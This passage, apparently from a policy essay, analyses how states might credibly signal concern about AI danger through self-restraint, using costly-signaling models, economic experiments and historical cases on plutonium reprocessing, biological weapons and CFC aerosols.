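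(0.9 + 0.1m) / (0.1 + 0.9m).

| Probability that an unworried sender would do the same (m) | Likelihood ratio | Posterior from a 10% prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 4.8 | 35% |
| 0.25 | 2.8 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 16% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 10% |

At m = 0 the ratio is 9, which a statement alone would reach only if the receiver were certain of the sender's honesty. A restriction that separates sincere from insincere senders can therefore substitute for a good reputation. But small doubts greatly reduce the ratio here too, and they can arise without deceit. A laboratory may delay a model because it is short of chips, or because the model costs too much to run. Yoder counts such ambiguity about motives among the main obstacles to reassurance between states.

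### Hermalin's leader

An economic model of teamwork closely matches this situation. Hermalin (1998), in *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership*, asked how a leader can induce rational people to follow her when she has an incentive to mislead them. Wallis, Dollery and Ho (2002), in *Leadership and Economic Theory*, set out the model. A team's output is the sum of its members' efforts multiplied by θ, which measures how productive effort is. Each member gets a share of the output but bears the full burden of his or her own effort. Only the leader learns θ before the work begins. Because she shares in the output, she wants the others to work hard whatever θ is, so they disregard her if she simply announces that θ is high.

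Followers can believe a leader if she works first and they can see how hard she works. Suppose there is one leader and one follower. Each unit of effort by either of them earns each of them 1 if the project is poor and 2 if it is good, and an effort of e costs the person who makes it e²/2. Someone who knew the project's quality would put in an effort of 1 on a poor project and 2 on a good one.

A leader who passed off a poor project as good would raise the follower's effort from 1 to 2 and gain 1. To do so she would have to work harder than she would like. Working at x instead of 1 on a poor project costs her (x − 1)²/2, and this reaches 1 when

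x = 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41.

The leader of a good project therefore puts in 2.41 units of effort, a level that the leader of a poor one would not gain by copying. Working beyond 2 units lowers her payoff by about 0.09, while convincing the follower raises it by 2. The pair end up better off than if both had known θ from the start, because people who get only a share of what they produce tend to work too little.

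To apply Hermalin's model to a warning, let θ stand for the severity of the danger and let restraint replace effort. The leader is the state that knows more about the danger, and it restrains itself first. In the model, the leader has to work harder than she would choose to if everyone already knew the truth. A state may likewise have to accept tighter limits than it thinks the danger requires, and a receiver should look for those extra limits.

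Rivalry, however, increases the gain from a false warning. Hermalin's leader benefits from the follower's effort only through their shared output, but a state also benefits from a rival's restraint because the rival falls behind. Suppose this extra benefit adds 7 to the leader's gain from each unit of the follower's effort. Passing off a poor project as good then brings the leader 8 instead of 1, and x has to rise to 5 before imitation stops being worthwhile. A person can perhaps work that hard, but a state's restraint is limited because it can't do less AI development than none. If a complete halt counts as 4, even that won't distinguish a worried state from an unworried one.

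A state's restraint is also easier to reverse and harder to observe than the leader's work. The state can resume development as soon as its rival has slowed, whereas the leader cannot take back work she has already done. A foreign government also has to make sure that no secret project is running, while the follower can watch the leader work.

Hermalin's leader can also convince her followers by making a sacrifice for their benefit. Wallis and colleagues mention a team leader who buys pizza for people working evenings on a big project. The sacrifice persuades because a leader who knew the project was poor would not think it worth the money. It is a transfer, so it leaves the team's total welfare unchanged. Between states, the equivalent might be giving the rival computing power or valuable research.

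### Inference or reciprocity

People tend to return favors, so a follower may contribute because the leader did, even if the follower has learned nothing from the leader's choice. Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2007), in *Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games*, designed an experiment to distinguish this reciprocity from inference.

In the experiment, 192 students at the University of Nottingham played 18 rounds in changing pairs, each with a leader and a follower. Each player could keep 40 pence or contribute. A contribution paid each player 0, 30 or 60 pence, with equal probability, and the leader always knew which amount it would be. In some sessions the follower knew too. Sessions also varied in whether the follower saw the leader's choice before choosing.

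When the return is 30 pence, a leader who contributes loses 10 pence on her own contribution but gains 30 if the follower copies her.

| | Follower does not know the return | Follower knows the return |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders contributing at 30 pence, choice hidden | 15% | 16% |
| Leaders contributing at 30 pence, choice visible | 75% | 27% |
| Followers who copied a visible contribution | 81% (all rounds) | 33% (30-pence rounds) |
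| Average contributions per session, choice hidden | 76.75 | 86.50 |
| Average contributions per session, choice visible | 117.25 | 80.75 |

When followers were uninformed, letting them see the leader's choice raised total contributions by about half. When they already knew the return, seeing the choice made no significant difference. A third of informed followers reciprocated the leader's contribution even though it cost them money, but this reciprocity was too weak to raise the total. Potters and colleagues concluded that signaling explained the leaders' success. Uninformed followers also earned more by copying a leader who contributed, averaging 91.0 pence compared with 85.9 for those who did not. In Cai and Wang's experiment with messages alone, by contrast, receivers would have earned more by ignoring the messages.

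Leaders in this game had little temptation to deceive, though. When the return was 0, contributing cost a leader 40 pence, and a deceived follower's contribution earned her nothing. A state, by contrast, gets ahead if it frightens its rival into stopping with a false warning. The experiment therefore shows that people can interpret a costly example in the easy case, where leaders gain nothing by setting a false one.

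Meidinger and Villeval (2002), in *Leadership in Teams*, tested Hermalin's theory directly and found that leading by example worked more through reciprocity than through signaling. Potters and colleagues attribute this different result to the experiment's design. Meidinger and Villeval's game was more complicated, had several equilibria and had people play together repeatedly, which gives players more opportunity to reciprocate. Relations between governments resemble that game more than they resemble an 18-round game among anonymous students.

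A rival may answer restraint with restraint out of reciprocity, without changing its mind about the danger. Beijing might match an American pause out of courtesy, or to keep a bargain going, while still putting the probability of danger at 10%. A government inclined to reciprocate should also keep that inclination separate from its estimate of the risk, because a generous act by a sender that isn't worried is not evidence of danger, even though it deserves a response.

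Meidinger and Villeval also found that a leader's sacrifice worked as a truthful signal only when the follower did not receive what she gave up. This is awkward for diplomats, who would usually prefer to offer the other side something. If the result holds between states, an American laboratory would make its country's warnings more convincing to Beijing by leaving a finished model unused than by giving Beijing access to it.

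### Four ways of paying

A restriction's credibility also depends on when the sender bears the cost and whether it can avoid it. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds of costly signal. A leader can *sink costs* by doing something immediately costly, such as mobilizing troops, or *tie hands* by making a commitment that the public will punish him for breaking. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that this distinction mixes two separate questions: whether the sender bears the cost now or later, and whether the cost depends on what the sender does. Combining the answers gives four kinds of cost.

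| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | An example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | A government builds expensive laboratories for testing AI systems |
| Tied hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A president publicly promises not to allow AI training above a certain scale |
| Installment | Later, whatever it does | A state commits itself to ten years of payments for outside inspectors |
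| Reducible | Now, but it recovers some of the cost if it keeps its word | A company leaves a deposit with a third party, which returns it if the company respects a limit |

A pure sunk cost is the same for worried and unworried senders, so k_D equals k_N and no value of B satisfies the separating condition. Sunk costs can still be informative if the two senders gain different amounts from being believed. Suppose each gains 10 when its rival falls behind, and the worried sender gains another 8 because a careful rival is less likely to cause an accident. Spending 12 is then worthwhile only for the worried sender.

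A state can also tie its hands by making a promise that it would be punished for breaking. Worried and unworried states can make the same promise, but the unworried state expects to want to break it as soon as a larger model looks profitable, so it expects to lose more by making the promise. This difference depends on someone punishing the breach, and American voters might forgive a president who abandoned a limit on AI to stay ahead of China.

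A sender that relies on installment costs may later stop incurring them. Quek suggests that it may therefore also need to tie its hands, for example by committing to the costs in a treaty.

Some reducible costs are preparations that lower the harm or expense of acting on a belief later. Quek's examples include building bomb shelters and President Kennedy's evacuation of military families from the American base at Guantanamo during the Cuban missile crisis. Such measures did little to improve the chances of winning a war, but they would have reduced the harm from fighting one. A government that expected AI systems to get out of control might similarly pay to make sure hospitals and power grids could run without them. It would recover much of the expense if it had to shut the systems down. Good backups also protect against ordinary hackers, so a skeptic should ask whether the spending goes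 beyond what that threat would justify.

In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either sunk-cost or tied-hands signals. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon found it puzzling that the logic ruling out bluffing in the model does not seem to apply in every real case.

Quek tested all four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each person read that country X had threatened war unless country Z withdrew from a disputed territory, and that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale that ended at "extremely costly". They rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

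| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A low cost made the threat significantly more credible only when the cost was reducible. In the other three experiments, the low-cost threat was slightly less credible than the free one, though not significantly. Someone who could have paid 10 but chose to pay 2 may look half-hearted. A high cost clearly increased credibility when it was sunk or reducible, and modestly when it tied hands. When the cost was paid in installments, the difference in credibility between a cost of 10 and a cost of 0 was not statistically significant.

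These scores are not a reliable way to rank the four kinds. A cost of 0 is the same in every experiment, yet its scores range from 3.11 to 4.45. That gap can only come from the wording or from chance, and it is larger than the effect of a high cost in three of the four experiments. The respondents were also judging a threat rather than a claim about the world, and Quek told them the cost, which a government would have to estimate.

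In 2023 CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, published a brief that appears to be the first extended application of these ideas to AI. It covers military AI, the promotion of democratic values in AI, and companies' releases of large language models. It gives examples of each mechanism, including public commitments to test models (tied hands), testing facilities (sunk costs), tools that account for chip use in data centers (installments), and investment in interpretable models (reducible costs).

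Several of these would be weak evidence that a sender fears its own technology. A company might well invest in interpretable models because customers prefer them, even if it weren't worried about danger. CSET also defines costly signals as those for which the sender suffers a loss if it backs down. That doesn't fit sunk costs, which the sender bears even if it keeps its word. The brief is more useful as a list of actions a government could take than as a guide to how much each should change anyone's mind.

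### When the prize is decisive advantage

The separating condition fails when B is large, and some people expect AI to make it enormous. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers the extreme case, a "decisive strategic advantage" that would let one country get its way in everything indefinitely. Patell and Guest doubt that such an advantage is certain or even possible, but they worry that other governments might fear it enough to attack the United States before it gained one. They therefore ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them.

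A government's intentions for AI are separate from its beliefs about the danger. It could think AI perfectly controllable and still promise not to use it for conquest, or think it uncontrollable and still have ambitions of conquest. One proposal for showing peaceful intentions is to keep a large number of American AI chips in another country, which could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. American companies would go on using the chips remotely in the meantime. This might reassure Beijing about conquest, but it would give almost no evidence that Washington believes AI is dangerous, because AI development could continue as before and an unworried government would find the arrangement no more burdensome than a worried one.

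Sunk costs work badly as signals in this setting. Suppose a peaceful state gains 10 from avoiding a preventive attack. An aggressive state gains the same 10, plus the chance to dominate everyone later, worth another 50. An expense would have to exceed 60 to deter the aggressive state from posing as peaceful, but the peaceful state would never spend more than 10. Installment costs fail for the same reason. Tied hands could work in principle, but the penalty for breaking the promise would have to outweigh the gains from domination, and a state that dominated the others might no longer care what they thought of it.

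With warnings about danger, the difference in gains can be reversed, with the worried sender gaining more, as in the example where it gained an extra 8. Sunk costs then work better as signals than Patell and Guest find.

They describe two further difficulties that bear on warnings. The *power-shift problem* is that a state's conduct today may be a poor guide to its conduct once it is far stronger, and that costs which seem heavy now may later seem trivial. A country that expects AI to multiply its economy several times over might readily give up a hundred billion dollars.

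However, the same expectation can increase what a state gives up through restraint, if restraint puts its lead at risk. Suppose an unworried state values winning the AI race at 1,000, and being believed would raise its chance of winning by 10 percentage points, so B is 100. If a pause cuts that chance by 5 points, the state loses 50 and still gains overall by faking concern. If the pause cuts the chance by 15 points, it loses 150 and no longer gains by faking. The value of winning scales both the loss and the gain, so faking leaves the state worse off whenever the restriction lowers its chance of winning by more than the rival's response raises it. A worried sender can accept such a restriction more easily, because it doubts that it could control what it would win.

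The *type-shift problem* is that a government's leaders and their aims can change. Patell and Guest note that rivals may expect a government to turn aggressive as dominance comes within reach. The problem weakens a warning less than a promise. If an American administration halts a project because of what its scientists found, and the next one restarts it, the halt is still evidence of what the scientists found. But a state that had held back in return would still have to worry about the restart.

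Patell and Guest consider reducible costs among the more promising signals because they don't depend on anyone's indignation. But they also list problems with holding chips or money abroad as a deposit. The United States could do as it pleased once it got the deposit back, politically acceptable sums might be too small to matter, and a country with overwhelming power might take the deposit back by force. Patell and Guest are more optimistic if rivals are unsure whether decisive advantage is possible or whether the United States would abuse it, since a modest gain in confidence might be enough to prevent a war. A skeptic's belief in an AI danger can also rise without reaching certainty.

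### Restrictions on rivals

The restrictions discussed so far are self-imposed, but the United States also restricts China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. American officials and executives sometimes defend these export controls as a safety measure, but the controls are very weak evidence of danger. They reduce American companies' sales somewhat and may encourage China to build up its own industry, but they also hold back a rival. That is useful to the United States whether or not AI can escape control, so even a government that wasn't worried about AI would have good reason to impose them.

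A sincere government would also impose export controls. If advanced AI is dangerous, every additional laboratory at the frontier makes an accident more likely, and a longer lead gives the most advanced laboratories time to be careful. This is why Amodei can consistently support both a slowdown and export controls. Beijing therefore cannot treat the controls as proof of bad faith. If a government would impose them 90% of the time when the danger is real and 80% of the time when it is not, the likelihood ratio is about 1.1, and a receiver that starts out 10% confident that the danger is real should move to 11%.

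The controls do more harm to the credibility of other signals. They lengthen the American lead, so the United States gives up less by restraining itself, as in the example where k_N fell from 15 to 6. Once the rival can't catch up during a pause, pausing may no longer separate worried from unworried senders. Washington can reasonably think that the controls make a pause safer, but it should then expect the pause to do less to convince Beijing.

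Lifting the controls would not solve this problem. Suppose an unworried American government would lose 6 by selling China advanced chips, because it would give up some of its advantage, and a worried one would lose 12, because it also fears what Chinese laboratories might build. If B is 10, only the unworried government will sell. Selling the chips may be the concession China would most welcome as a sign of goodwill, but it would then show that Washington did not believe its own warning.

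A limit that applied equally to American and Chinese laboratories would avoid some of these difficulties. An American law capping the computing power anyone may use to train a model would burden American companies more than their competitors, because the American companies are the ones near the cap. Offering to accept such a cap if China does would require little sacrifice until China agreed, so a government that wasn't worried about AI could freely make the offer if it expected China to refuse.

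### Sincere senders who are mistaken

Even a perfectly separating restriction shows only that the sender is worried. The likelihood ratio of 9 for m = 0 in the table came entirely from assuming that the sender's methods are reliable. With the less reliable methods in the earlier example about sincerity, the ratio would be 2, however much the sender gave up.

Some senders believed in the danger before they examined the evidence. Suppose the founders of a laboratory set it up because they already feared AI, and they would conclude that their models were dangerous 95% of the time if the models were dangerous and 85% of the time if they were not. Sacrificing half their revenue could show that they were sincere, but the likelihood ratio would still be only about 1.1. The same sacrifice would be much stronger evidence from a company that used to dismiss such fears, just as advice is stronger evidence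 when it goes against the adviser's leanings.

Restraint can also reflect a small probability of a very large harm. Suppose a restriction means giving up benefits worth 15, and the sender thinks that with probability p it will prevent a harm of size H. The net cost of the restriction is 15 − pH, and the sender accepts it if

p ≥ (15 − B) / H.

With B = 10 and H = 50, the sender must think the danger is at least 10% likely. With H = 500, a probability of 1% is enough. A receiver that already put the danger at 10% might see the sender make a large sacrifice, conclude that the sender is nearly certain, and raise its own estimate, even though the sender thought the danger was less likely than the receiver did.

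The receiver can guard against this by asking the sender to state a probability along with the restriction, and to name the finding that led to the restriction. If a laboratory cancels a model shortly before release and identifies the test the model failed, the cancellation suggests the laboratory took the result seriously. Other laboratories can then run the test.

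## Three cases in which the United States restricted itself first

The United States has several times limited its own use of a technology while urging other countries to do the same. In 1969 it renounced biological weapons, but the Soviet Union secretly enlarged its own program. In 1977 it put off the commercial use of plutonium, but its allies mostly went ahead. In 1978 it banned most spray cans that used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that damage the ozone layer, and almost every country eventually gave up CFCs.

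### Plutonium

A nuclear reactor produces plutonium as it burns uranium, and *reprocessing* chemically separates that plutonium from the used fuel. Utilities can put the plutonium back into ordinary reactors (thermal recycle) or save it for *breeder* reactors, which make more plutonium than they consume. Governments can also use it to make bombs, as India did for its 1974 nuclear test.

Five days before the 1976 election, President Ford called for a delay of up to three years in opening a reprocessing plant at Barnwell, South Carolina. Jimmy Carter, who defeated him, went further. In *Nuclear Power Policy Statement on Decisions Reached Following a Review* (1977), Carter warned that the spread of reprocessing and similar technologies would vastly increase the risk of nuclear proliferation. He indefinitely deferred commercial reprocessing in the United States, refused Barnwell federal money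 and postponed commercial breeder reactors. His officials intended this as a signal. Declassified records in the National Security Archive's *Japan Announces Policy Change on Plutonium Overhang* (2018) include State Department advice that the domestic program, "more than any other element", would show other countries what the United States intended and that it had "no economic need" to proceed.

The economic argument weakened the signal. If reprocessing didn't pay, even a president who wasn't worried about bombs would lose little money by giving it up. The French nuclear official Bertrand Goldschmidt pointed out that no commercial reprocessing plant was operating in the United States at the end of 1976, and that Barnwell was still three years from completion (in the conference collection *Reconciling Energy Needs and Non-Proliferation*, Batista, Van Doren and colleagues, 1979). Carter also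 kept a large breeder research program. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he told the French prime minister, Raymond Barre, in 1977 that the United States was working on a breeder too.

Rossin, a former president of the American Nuclear Society, argues in *U.S. Policy on Spent Fuel Reprocessing* that the policy did serious harm, because utilities needed reprocessing for their long-term plans and the United States lost its technological lead. But the strength of a signal depends on what the sender expects to lose, and Rossin reports that Carter's advisers had concluded that even a 30-year delay would do the economy little harm. Carter also had political reasons. Martinez (2002), in *The Carter Administration and the Evolution of American Nuclear Nonproliferation Policy, 1977–1981*, writes that Carter came out against reprocessing early in his campaign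 to gain credibility with environmentalists. If there was an even chance that an unworried president would have made the same decision, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.7, on the earlier assumptions about how reliable the sender's methods are.

Other governments could also see what the United States might gain. Rossin says that some European leaders suspected the United States, which was rich in coal, oil and gas, of seeking an economic advantage and trying to recover its world leadership in nuclear energy. Carter's statement gave them grounds for suspicion. He contrasted American coal with other countries' dependence on foreign oil, and he promised that the United States would produce more enriched uranium and sell it abroad, where countries that gave up plutonium would need more of it.

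At the Bonn conference, the Brazilian diplomat Paulo Nogueira Batista asked whether the American position could reflect "a strict and sole concern" about nuclear weapons. He allowed that the concern might be partly legitimate but noted that the nuclear powers were still producing plutonium for their own bombs. Goldschmidt recalled that in 1943 the United States had withheld plutonium technology from Britain and Canada, mainly, he thought, to protect its commercial prospects after the war. Lellouche (1981) notes in *Breaking the rules without quite stopping the bomb* that each side was suspicious of the other's commercial motives throughout the controversy, and the French and West Germans did have reprocessing plants to sell.

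#### Tokai Mura and the fuel-cycle evaluation

Japan was about to open a reprocessing plant at Tokai Mura, and the United States had a say because it had supplied the fuel. Prime Minister Fukuda called Japan's nuclear energy goals a matter of "life and death". In September 1977 the two governments reached a compromise. Japan could reprocess a limited amount of American fuel for two years while it experimented with co-processing, which leaves the plutonium mixed with uranium so that nobody can use the product directly in a weapon. In return, Japan delayed a plant for converting plutonium into solid form, on which it had already spent $5 million, and put off any major move toward a second, much larger reprocessing plant.

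Japan made a real concession, but this doesn't show that Carter's example had persuaded it. Tokyo needed American consent to use the fuel and could have accepted the delay to get it. Congress made the pressure more explicit in 1978 with a law that required Washington to renegotiate its nuclear agreements. The European Community faced an embargo on American nuclear exports if it refused. Gerard Smith, Carter's chief negotiator on these questions, told him that year in *Letter From Ambassador-at-Large and Special Representative for Non-Proliferation Matters Smith* that Europeans resented this as duress. Smith also reported that the British and French disagreed with the deferral and did not want to give Washington a veto over their energy programs.

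Carter had proposed an international study of whether nuclear power could do without separated plutonium. The study, called the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, ran from October 1977 to February 1980. Smith summarized the results for the president in *Nonproliferation Strategy for 1980 and Beyond* (Vance and Smith, 1980). Participants generally accepted that thermal recycle had little if any economic advantage at current prices, and they agreed that a few large reprocessing plants would be safer than many small ones. But they wanted to keep the breeder option open, and they found no technical fix that would remove most of the risk from reprocessing. When participants disagreed, the United States was usually in a small minority.

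The evaluation only partly supported Carter's warning. It was not very independent, since many of the participating governments had plutonium programs to defend. It also could not measure the main quantity in dispute, the probability that civilian plutonium in one country would lead to bombs in another.

#### Limited influence and Reagan's reversal

By 1980 Carter's officials recognized that the policy had not worked as intended. Smith told Carter that American influence over nuclear trade was "becoming increasingly limited" and that Japan and major European countries would continue their breeder programs whether or not Washington agreed. The Policy Review Committee's *Nonproliferation Planning Assumptions* (1980), a decision paper for the president, estimated that without new agreements more than 70% of European and Japanese spent fuel would be free of American control by 2000.

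Some officials thought Smith was giving up too soon. Gerald Oplinger of the National Security Council staff pointed out that Washington still controlled more than half of the fuel that the new French and British plants could reprocess, and nearly all the fuel for the planned Japanese plant. Robert Gallucci, then at the State Department, warned that abandoning the policy would raise doubts about America's commitment to its own goals.

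Lellouche argues that foreign resistance had already forced the Americans to change course, though officials close to Carter replied that they had never meant to threaten European interests. In Lellouche's account, foreign governments changed American policy more than the United States changed theirs.

President Reagan lifted the deferral in 1981. Frontline's *Presidential Actions* adds that he also allowed broader approvals for reprocessing American fuel in Europe and Japan. Yet nobody made a serious effort to revive commercial reprocessing in the United States. The country may have given up little in 1977, since a profitable industry would have come back. Or, as Rossin believes, years of uncertainty may have driven investors away. Either way, foreign governments had seen that one election could undo an "indefinite" restriction.

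Oplinger correctly predicted that the new plants would produce far more plutonium than breeders could use. Japan later accumulated about 48 tons of separated plutonium without a clear use for most of it, and its Monju breeder ran for only 250 days in more than 20 years. No country is known to have made a bomb from this stock, so Japan's surplus confirms the American forecast about supply but not the fear about weapons.

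### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon ended the American program to develop biological weapons for attack, without waiting for other countries to agree. He warned that such weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and could cause global epidemics. Over the next few years, the army destroyed its stocks, and much of its main research center at Fort Detrick, Maryland, was converted to cancer research.

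The United States gave up little by renouncing biological weapons. It had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and its commanders had little use for germs that might take days to work or blow back toward their own troops. But biological weapons could have given poorer countries a cheap means of mass killing. A worldwide ban would therefore have benefited the United States even if its government did not fear epidemics, so the renunciation was weak evidence that it did. Nixon also faced protests at home over chemical and biological arms.

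The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1972, banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and went on to develop a new generation of these weapons. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the decision to do so to some time between 1969 and 1971. The program used genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses more useful to the military than natural strains. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization.

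#### Why the Soviet Union did not follow

Many in the Soviet program did not believe the Americans had stopped. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote that he and his colleagues thought Washington had merely hidden its work. Alibek joined the program several years after Soviet leaders decided to expand it, so he is a better witness to what its scientists believed than to why the leaders acted.

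American intelligence had encouraged this disbelief. In *Polyakov's Run*, Garthoff (2000) asked whether the Americans who deceived the Soviets had been "a little too clever". According to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), the historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas found that American operatives had spread false stories of a secret weapons program that continued after 1969. The historians think Soviet officials increased production of an anthrax weapon at least partly because of these stories. They are more cautious about the larger decision in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which describes the deception as a terrible mistake that may have reinforced existing disbelief.

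A deception of this kind can cancel an honest signal. Suppose Moscow initially saw a 50% chance that the Americans had stopped, and thought they were four times as likely to destroy their stocks if they had stopped as if they had not. Seeing the stocks destroyed would raise its estimate to 80%. If its spies then reported that secret work continued, and Moscow thought such reports were five times as likely if the work had continued as if it had stopped, the estimate would fall to 44%. Secret reports also tend to seem more trustworthy than public announcements, because the receiver thinks it has obtained them against the sender's wishes.

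But the Soviet Union might have expanded its program even if it had believed Nixon. If the Americans had really disarmed, a secret Soviet arsenal would have been the only large one. Zilinskas also emphasizes pressures that had little to do with American conduct. Soviet biology had fallen far behind, and scientists who wanted to catch up in genetic engineering found they could get support by promising the military new weapons. Nixon's warning could not easily discourage people who hoped to make germs more controllable. The prospect of a devastating epidemic may have made the weapons more attractive to some officers.

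The files that could settle the matter remain secret, and nobody outside the Soviet Union could inspect the program at the time. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. A defector began to describe the program to British officials in 1989. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (History News Network, 2010) reports that even then Soviet leaders discussed how to keep concealing it. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the violation in 1992, twenty years after the convention opened for signature.

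### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. In March 1978 American regulators announced a ban on CFCs in nonessential aerosols, and the ban took effect over the following year.

The ban on CFCs in spray cans removed a major use of the chemicals at modest cost. Many consumers had already stopped buying the cans, and manufacturers could switch to simple pumps or to hydrocarbon gases, which were often cheaper. The United States did not ban CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners or foams, where they were harder to replace. An administration only mildly worried about ozone could therefore have accepted the ban, especially since voters favored it.

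Canada, Sweden and Norway adopted similar bans. The European Community, which had large producers in Britain, France and West Germany, did less. In 1980 it agreed to cut the use of CFCs in aerosols by 30% from the 1976 level and to cap its production capacity. The cap left plenty of room for growth, because European factories were not running at full capacity.

Europeans had some reason to doubt the science. The American National Academy of Sciences estimated the eventual loss of ozone at about 16% in 1979 but at only 2% to 4% in 1984. By the mid-1980s some European officials and producers also suspected that American companies had substitutes ready and wanted new rules to create a market for them. The suspicion grew when the American industry endorsed international limits in 1986. DuPont, the largest producer, had in fact cut back its research on substitutes early in the decade, when regulation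 seemed unlikely.

The two sides' proposals did little to reduce the distrust. In the talks that led to the Vienna Convention of 1985, the United States and its partners proposed a worldwide aerosol ban, while the Europeans proposed a cap on production capacity. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later observed that each side was offering controls it had already adopted, which would mainly burden the other. The United States had made a small sacrifice with its own ban in 1978, but by 1985 it lost nothing by asking others to match it.

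#### What the measurements added

In May 1985 three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about 40% since the 1970s. Nobody had predicted such a large loss. American satellite data soon confirmed it and showed that it extended over most of Antarctica. British scientists had no evident reason to help American chemical companies, and their own government was among the most reluctant to regulate CFCs.

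In early 1986, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme published a major assessment together with American agencies, the European Commission and the West German research ministry. About 150 scientists from many countries contributed. They found that atmospheric levels of the two main CFCs had nearly doubled in ten years and predicted substantial ozone loss if emissions continued. European institutions had helped to produce the assessment, so European governments could hardly dismiss it as an American claim.

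In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by 1999. Scientists had not yet settled what caused the ozone losses over Antarctica. Two weeks after the signing, researchers announced the strongest evidence, which came from flights that had measured high chlorine where ozone was low. The negotiators had acted on the broader assessment and on alarm over the Antarctic losses. Once scientists had established the cause, governments moved faster, and in 1990 they agreed to end CFC production in industrial countries by 2000.

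The timing suggests that the science did more than the American ban to bring about the treaty. The ban had been in force for seven years before the Antarctic discovery and had drawn only a weak response from the European Community, while the treaty followed the discovery within two and a half years. But the American industry's new position also mattered, and so did the threat of trade restrictions. Congress was considering them, and the protocol imposed them on countries that stayed out. A company that could lose its export markets had reason to support the treaty whether or not it accepted the science on chlorine.

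The ban's main contribution was probably evidence about the remedy, since it showed that a large economy could do without CFCs in most spray cans at little expense. This lowered the receiver's estimate of C, the loss from holding back needlessly, and so lowered the threshold C / (C + L), the probability of danger above which restraint was worthwhile. The evidence didn't depend on the sender's sincerity, because people could see in American shops that deodorant was still on sale.

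Carter had hoped to show something similar about plutonium. But the United States had coal, so its example could not show that Japan or France would be equally comfortable without breeder reactors. Any uranium shortage was also decades away.

### Comparing the restrictions

| | Plutonium | Biological weapons | CFC aerosols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable loss to an unworried United States | Small to moderate | Small | Small |
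| Whether others could see the restraint | Yes, for commercial plants | Only in part | Yes |
| How easily the United States could reverse it | Easily in law, harder in practice | Easily and perhaps secretly | Easily in law, but with little reason to |
| Independent evidence of the danger | Mixed | Little that bore on Soviet doubts | Strong from 1985 |
| What the main receivers did | Delayed some plans but mostly continued | Expanded in secret | Cut production after 1987 |

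How much the United States gave up does not explain the outcomes. Of the three restrictions, the aerosol ban probably required the smallest sacrifice from an unworried government, yet it preceded the most successful agreement. None of the three clearly met the separating condition, under which only a worried sender would restrain itself.

Visibility made more difference, at least in the biological case. A laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons, so neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could confirm that the other had stopped. A reprocessing plant is a large industrial site, and outsiders could see that Barnwell stood idle, but that was not enough to persuade France or Japan about plutonium.

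Reversibility matters most to a receiver that might follow the sender's example. If France had closed its reprocessing plants in 1977, it would have seen Reagan lift the American deferral four years later. The risk of reversal was smaller with aerosols because American manufacturers had switched to cheaper propellants and had no reason to switch back.

The strength of the independent evidence best matches the outcomes. It was strong only for ozone, where scientists could measure the damage directly, and confirmation from outside the United States made American motives less important. But the ozone case also differed from the others because cheap substitutes existed for many uses and countries that stayed out faced penalties. Three cases are too few to show how much each factor contributed.

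### Belief without imitation

Receivers may have believed the American warnings but declined to follow for other reasons. The plutonium records give considerable support to this explanation. In 1977 Ryukichi Imai, an adviser to Japan's foreign ministry, conceded to American officials that plutonium was "not an economic fuel" at present and that Japan did not need to commercialize it soon, but he still wanted Japan to master the technology. Barre told Carter that France was developing breeders because it had no coal, oil or gas. The Policy Review Committee's 1980 paper found that many countries now recognized the risks of plutonium, but that most of the key industrial countries cared more about energy security. It added that Britain and France regarded reprocessing for foreign customers as a major commercial interest.

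Governments may express concern about proliferation to an American diplomat simply to be polite, so their actions are more informative. In December 1976 France decided not to authorize new exports of reprocessing plants for the time being, and West Germany later adopted the same policy. Both continued to develop reprocessing at home. They seem to have accepted that plutonium was dangerous in countries that might want a bomb, but not that giving up their own plants would reduce the danger. *Plutonium, proliferation, and the price of reprocessing*, an article in Foreign Affairs, likewise reports that France and Britain disagreed with Washington about whether deferral could help contain proliferation.

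Two governments can therefore hold the same belief and act differently. Suppose the United States and France both put the probability that plutonium would spread dangerously at 50%, and both valued the harm their own restraint would prevent at 3. If needless restraint would harm the United States by 1 and France by 9, their thresholds are 25% and 75%, so the United States should hold back and France should carry on. A more convincing American signal might not have changed France's decision unless it raised France's estimate above 75%.

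The explanation works less well for biological weapons, because there is direct testimony of disbelief. But even without that disbelief, the scientists' interest in new technology and the generals' interest in a secret advantage could have produced the same program.

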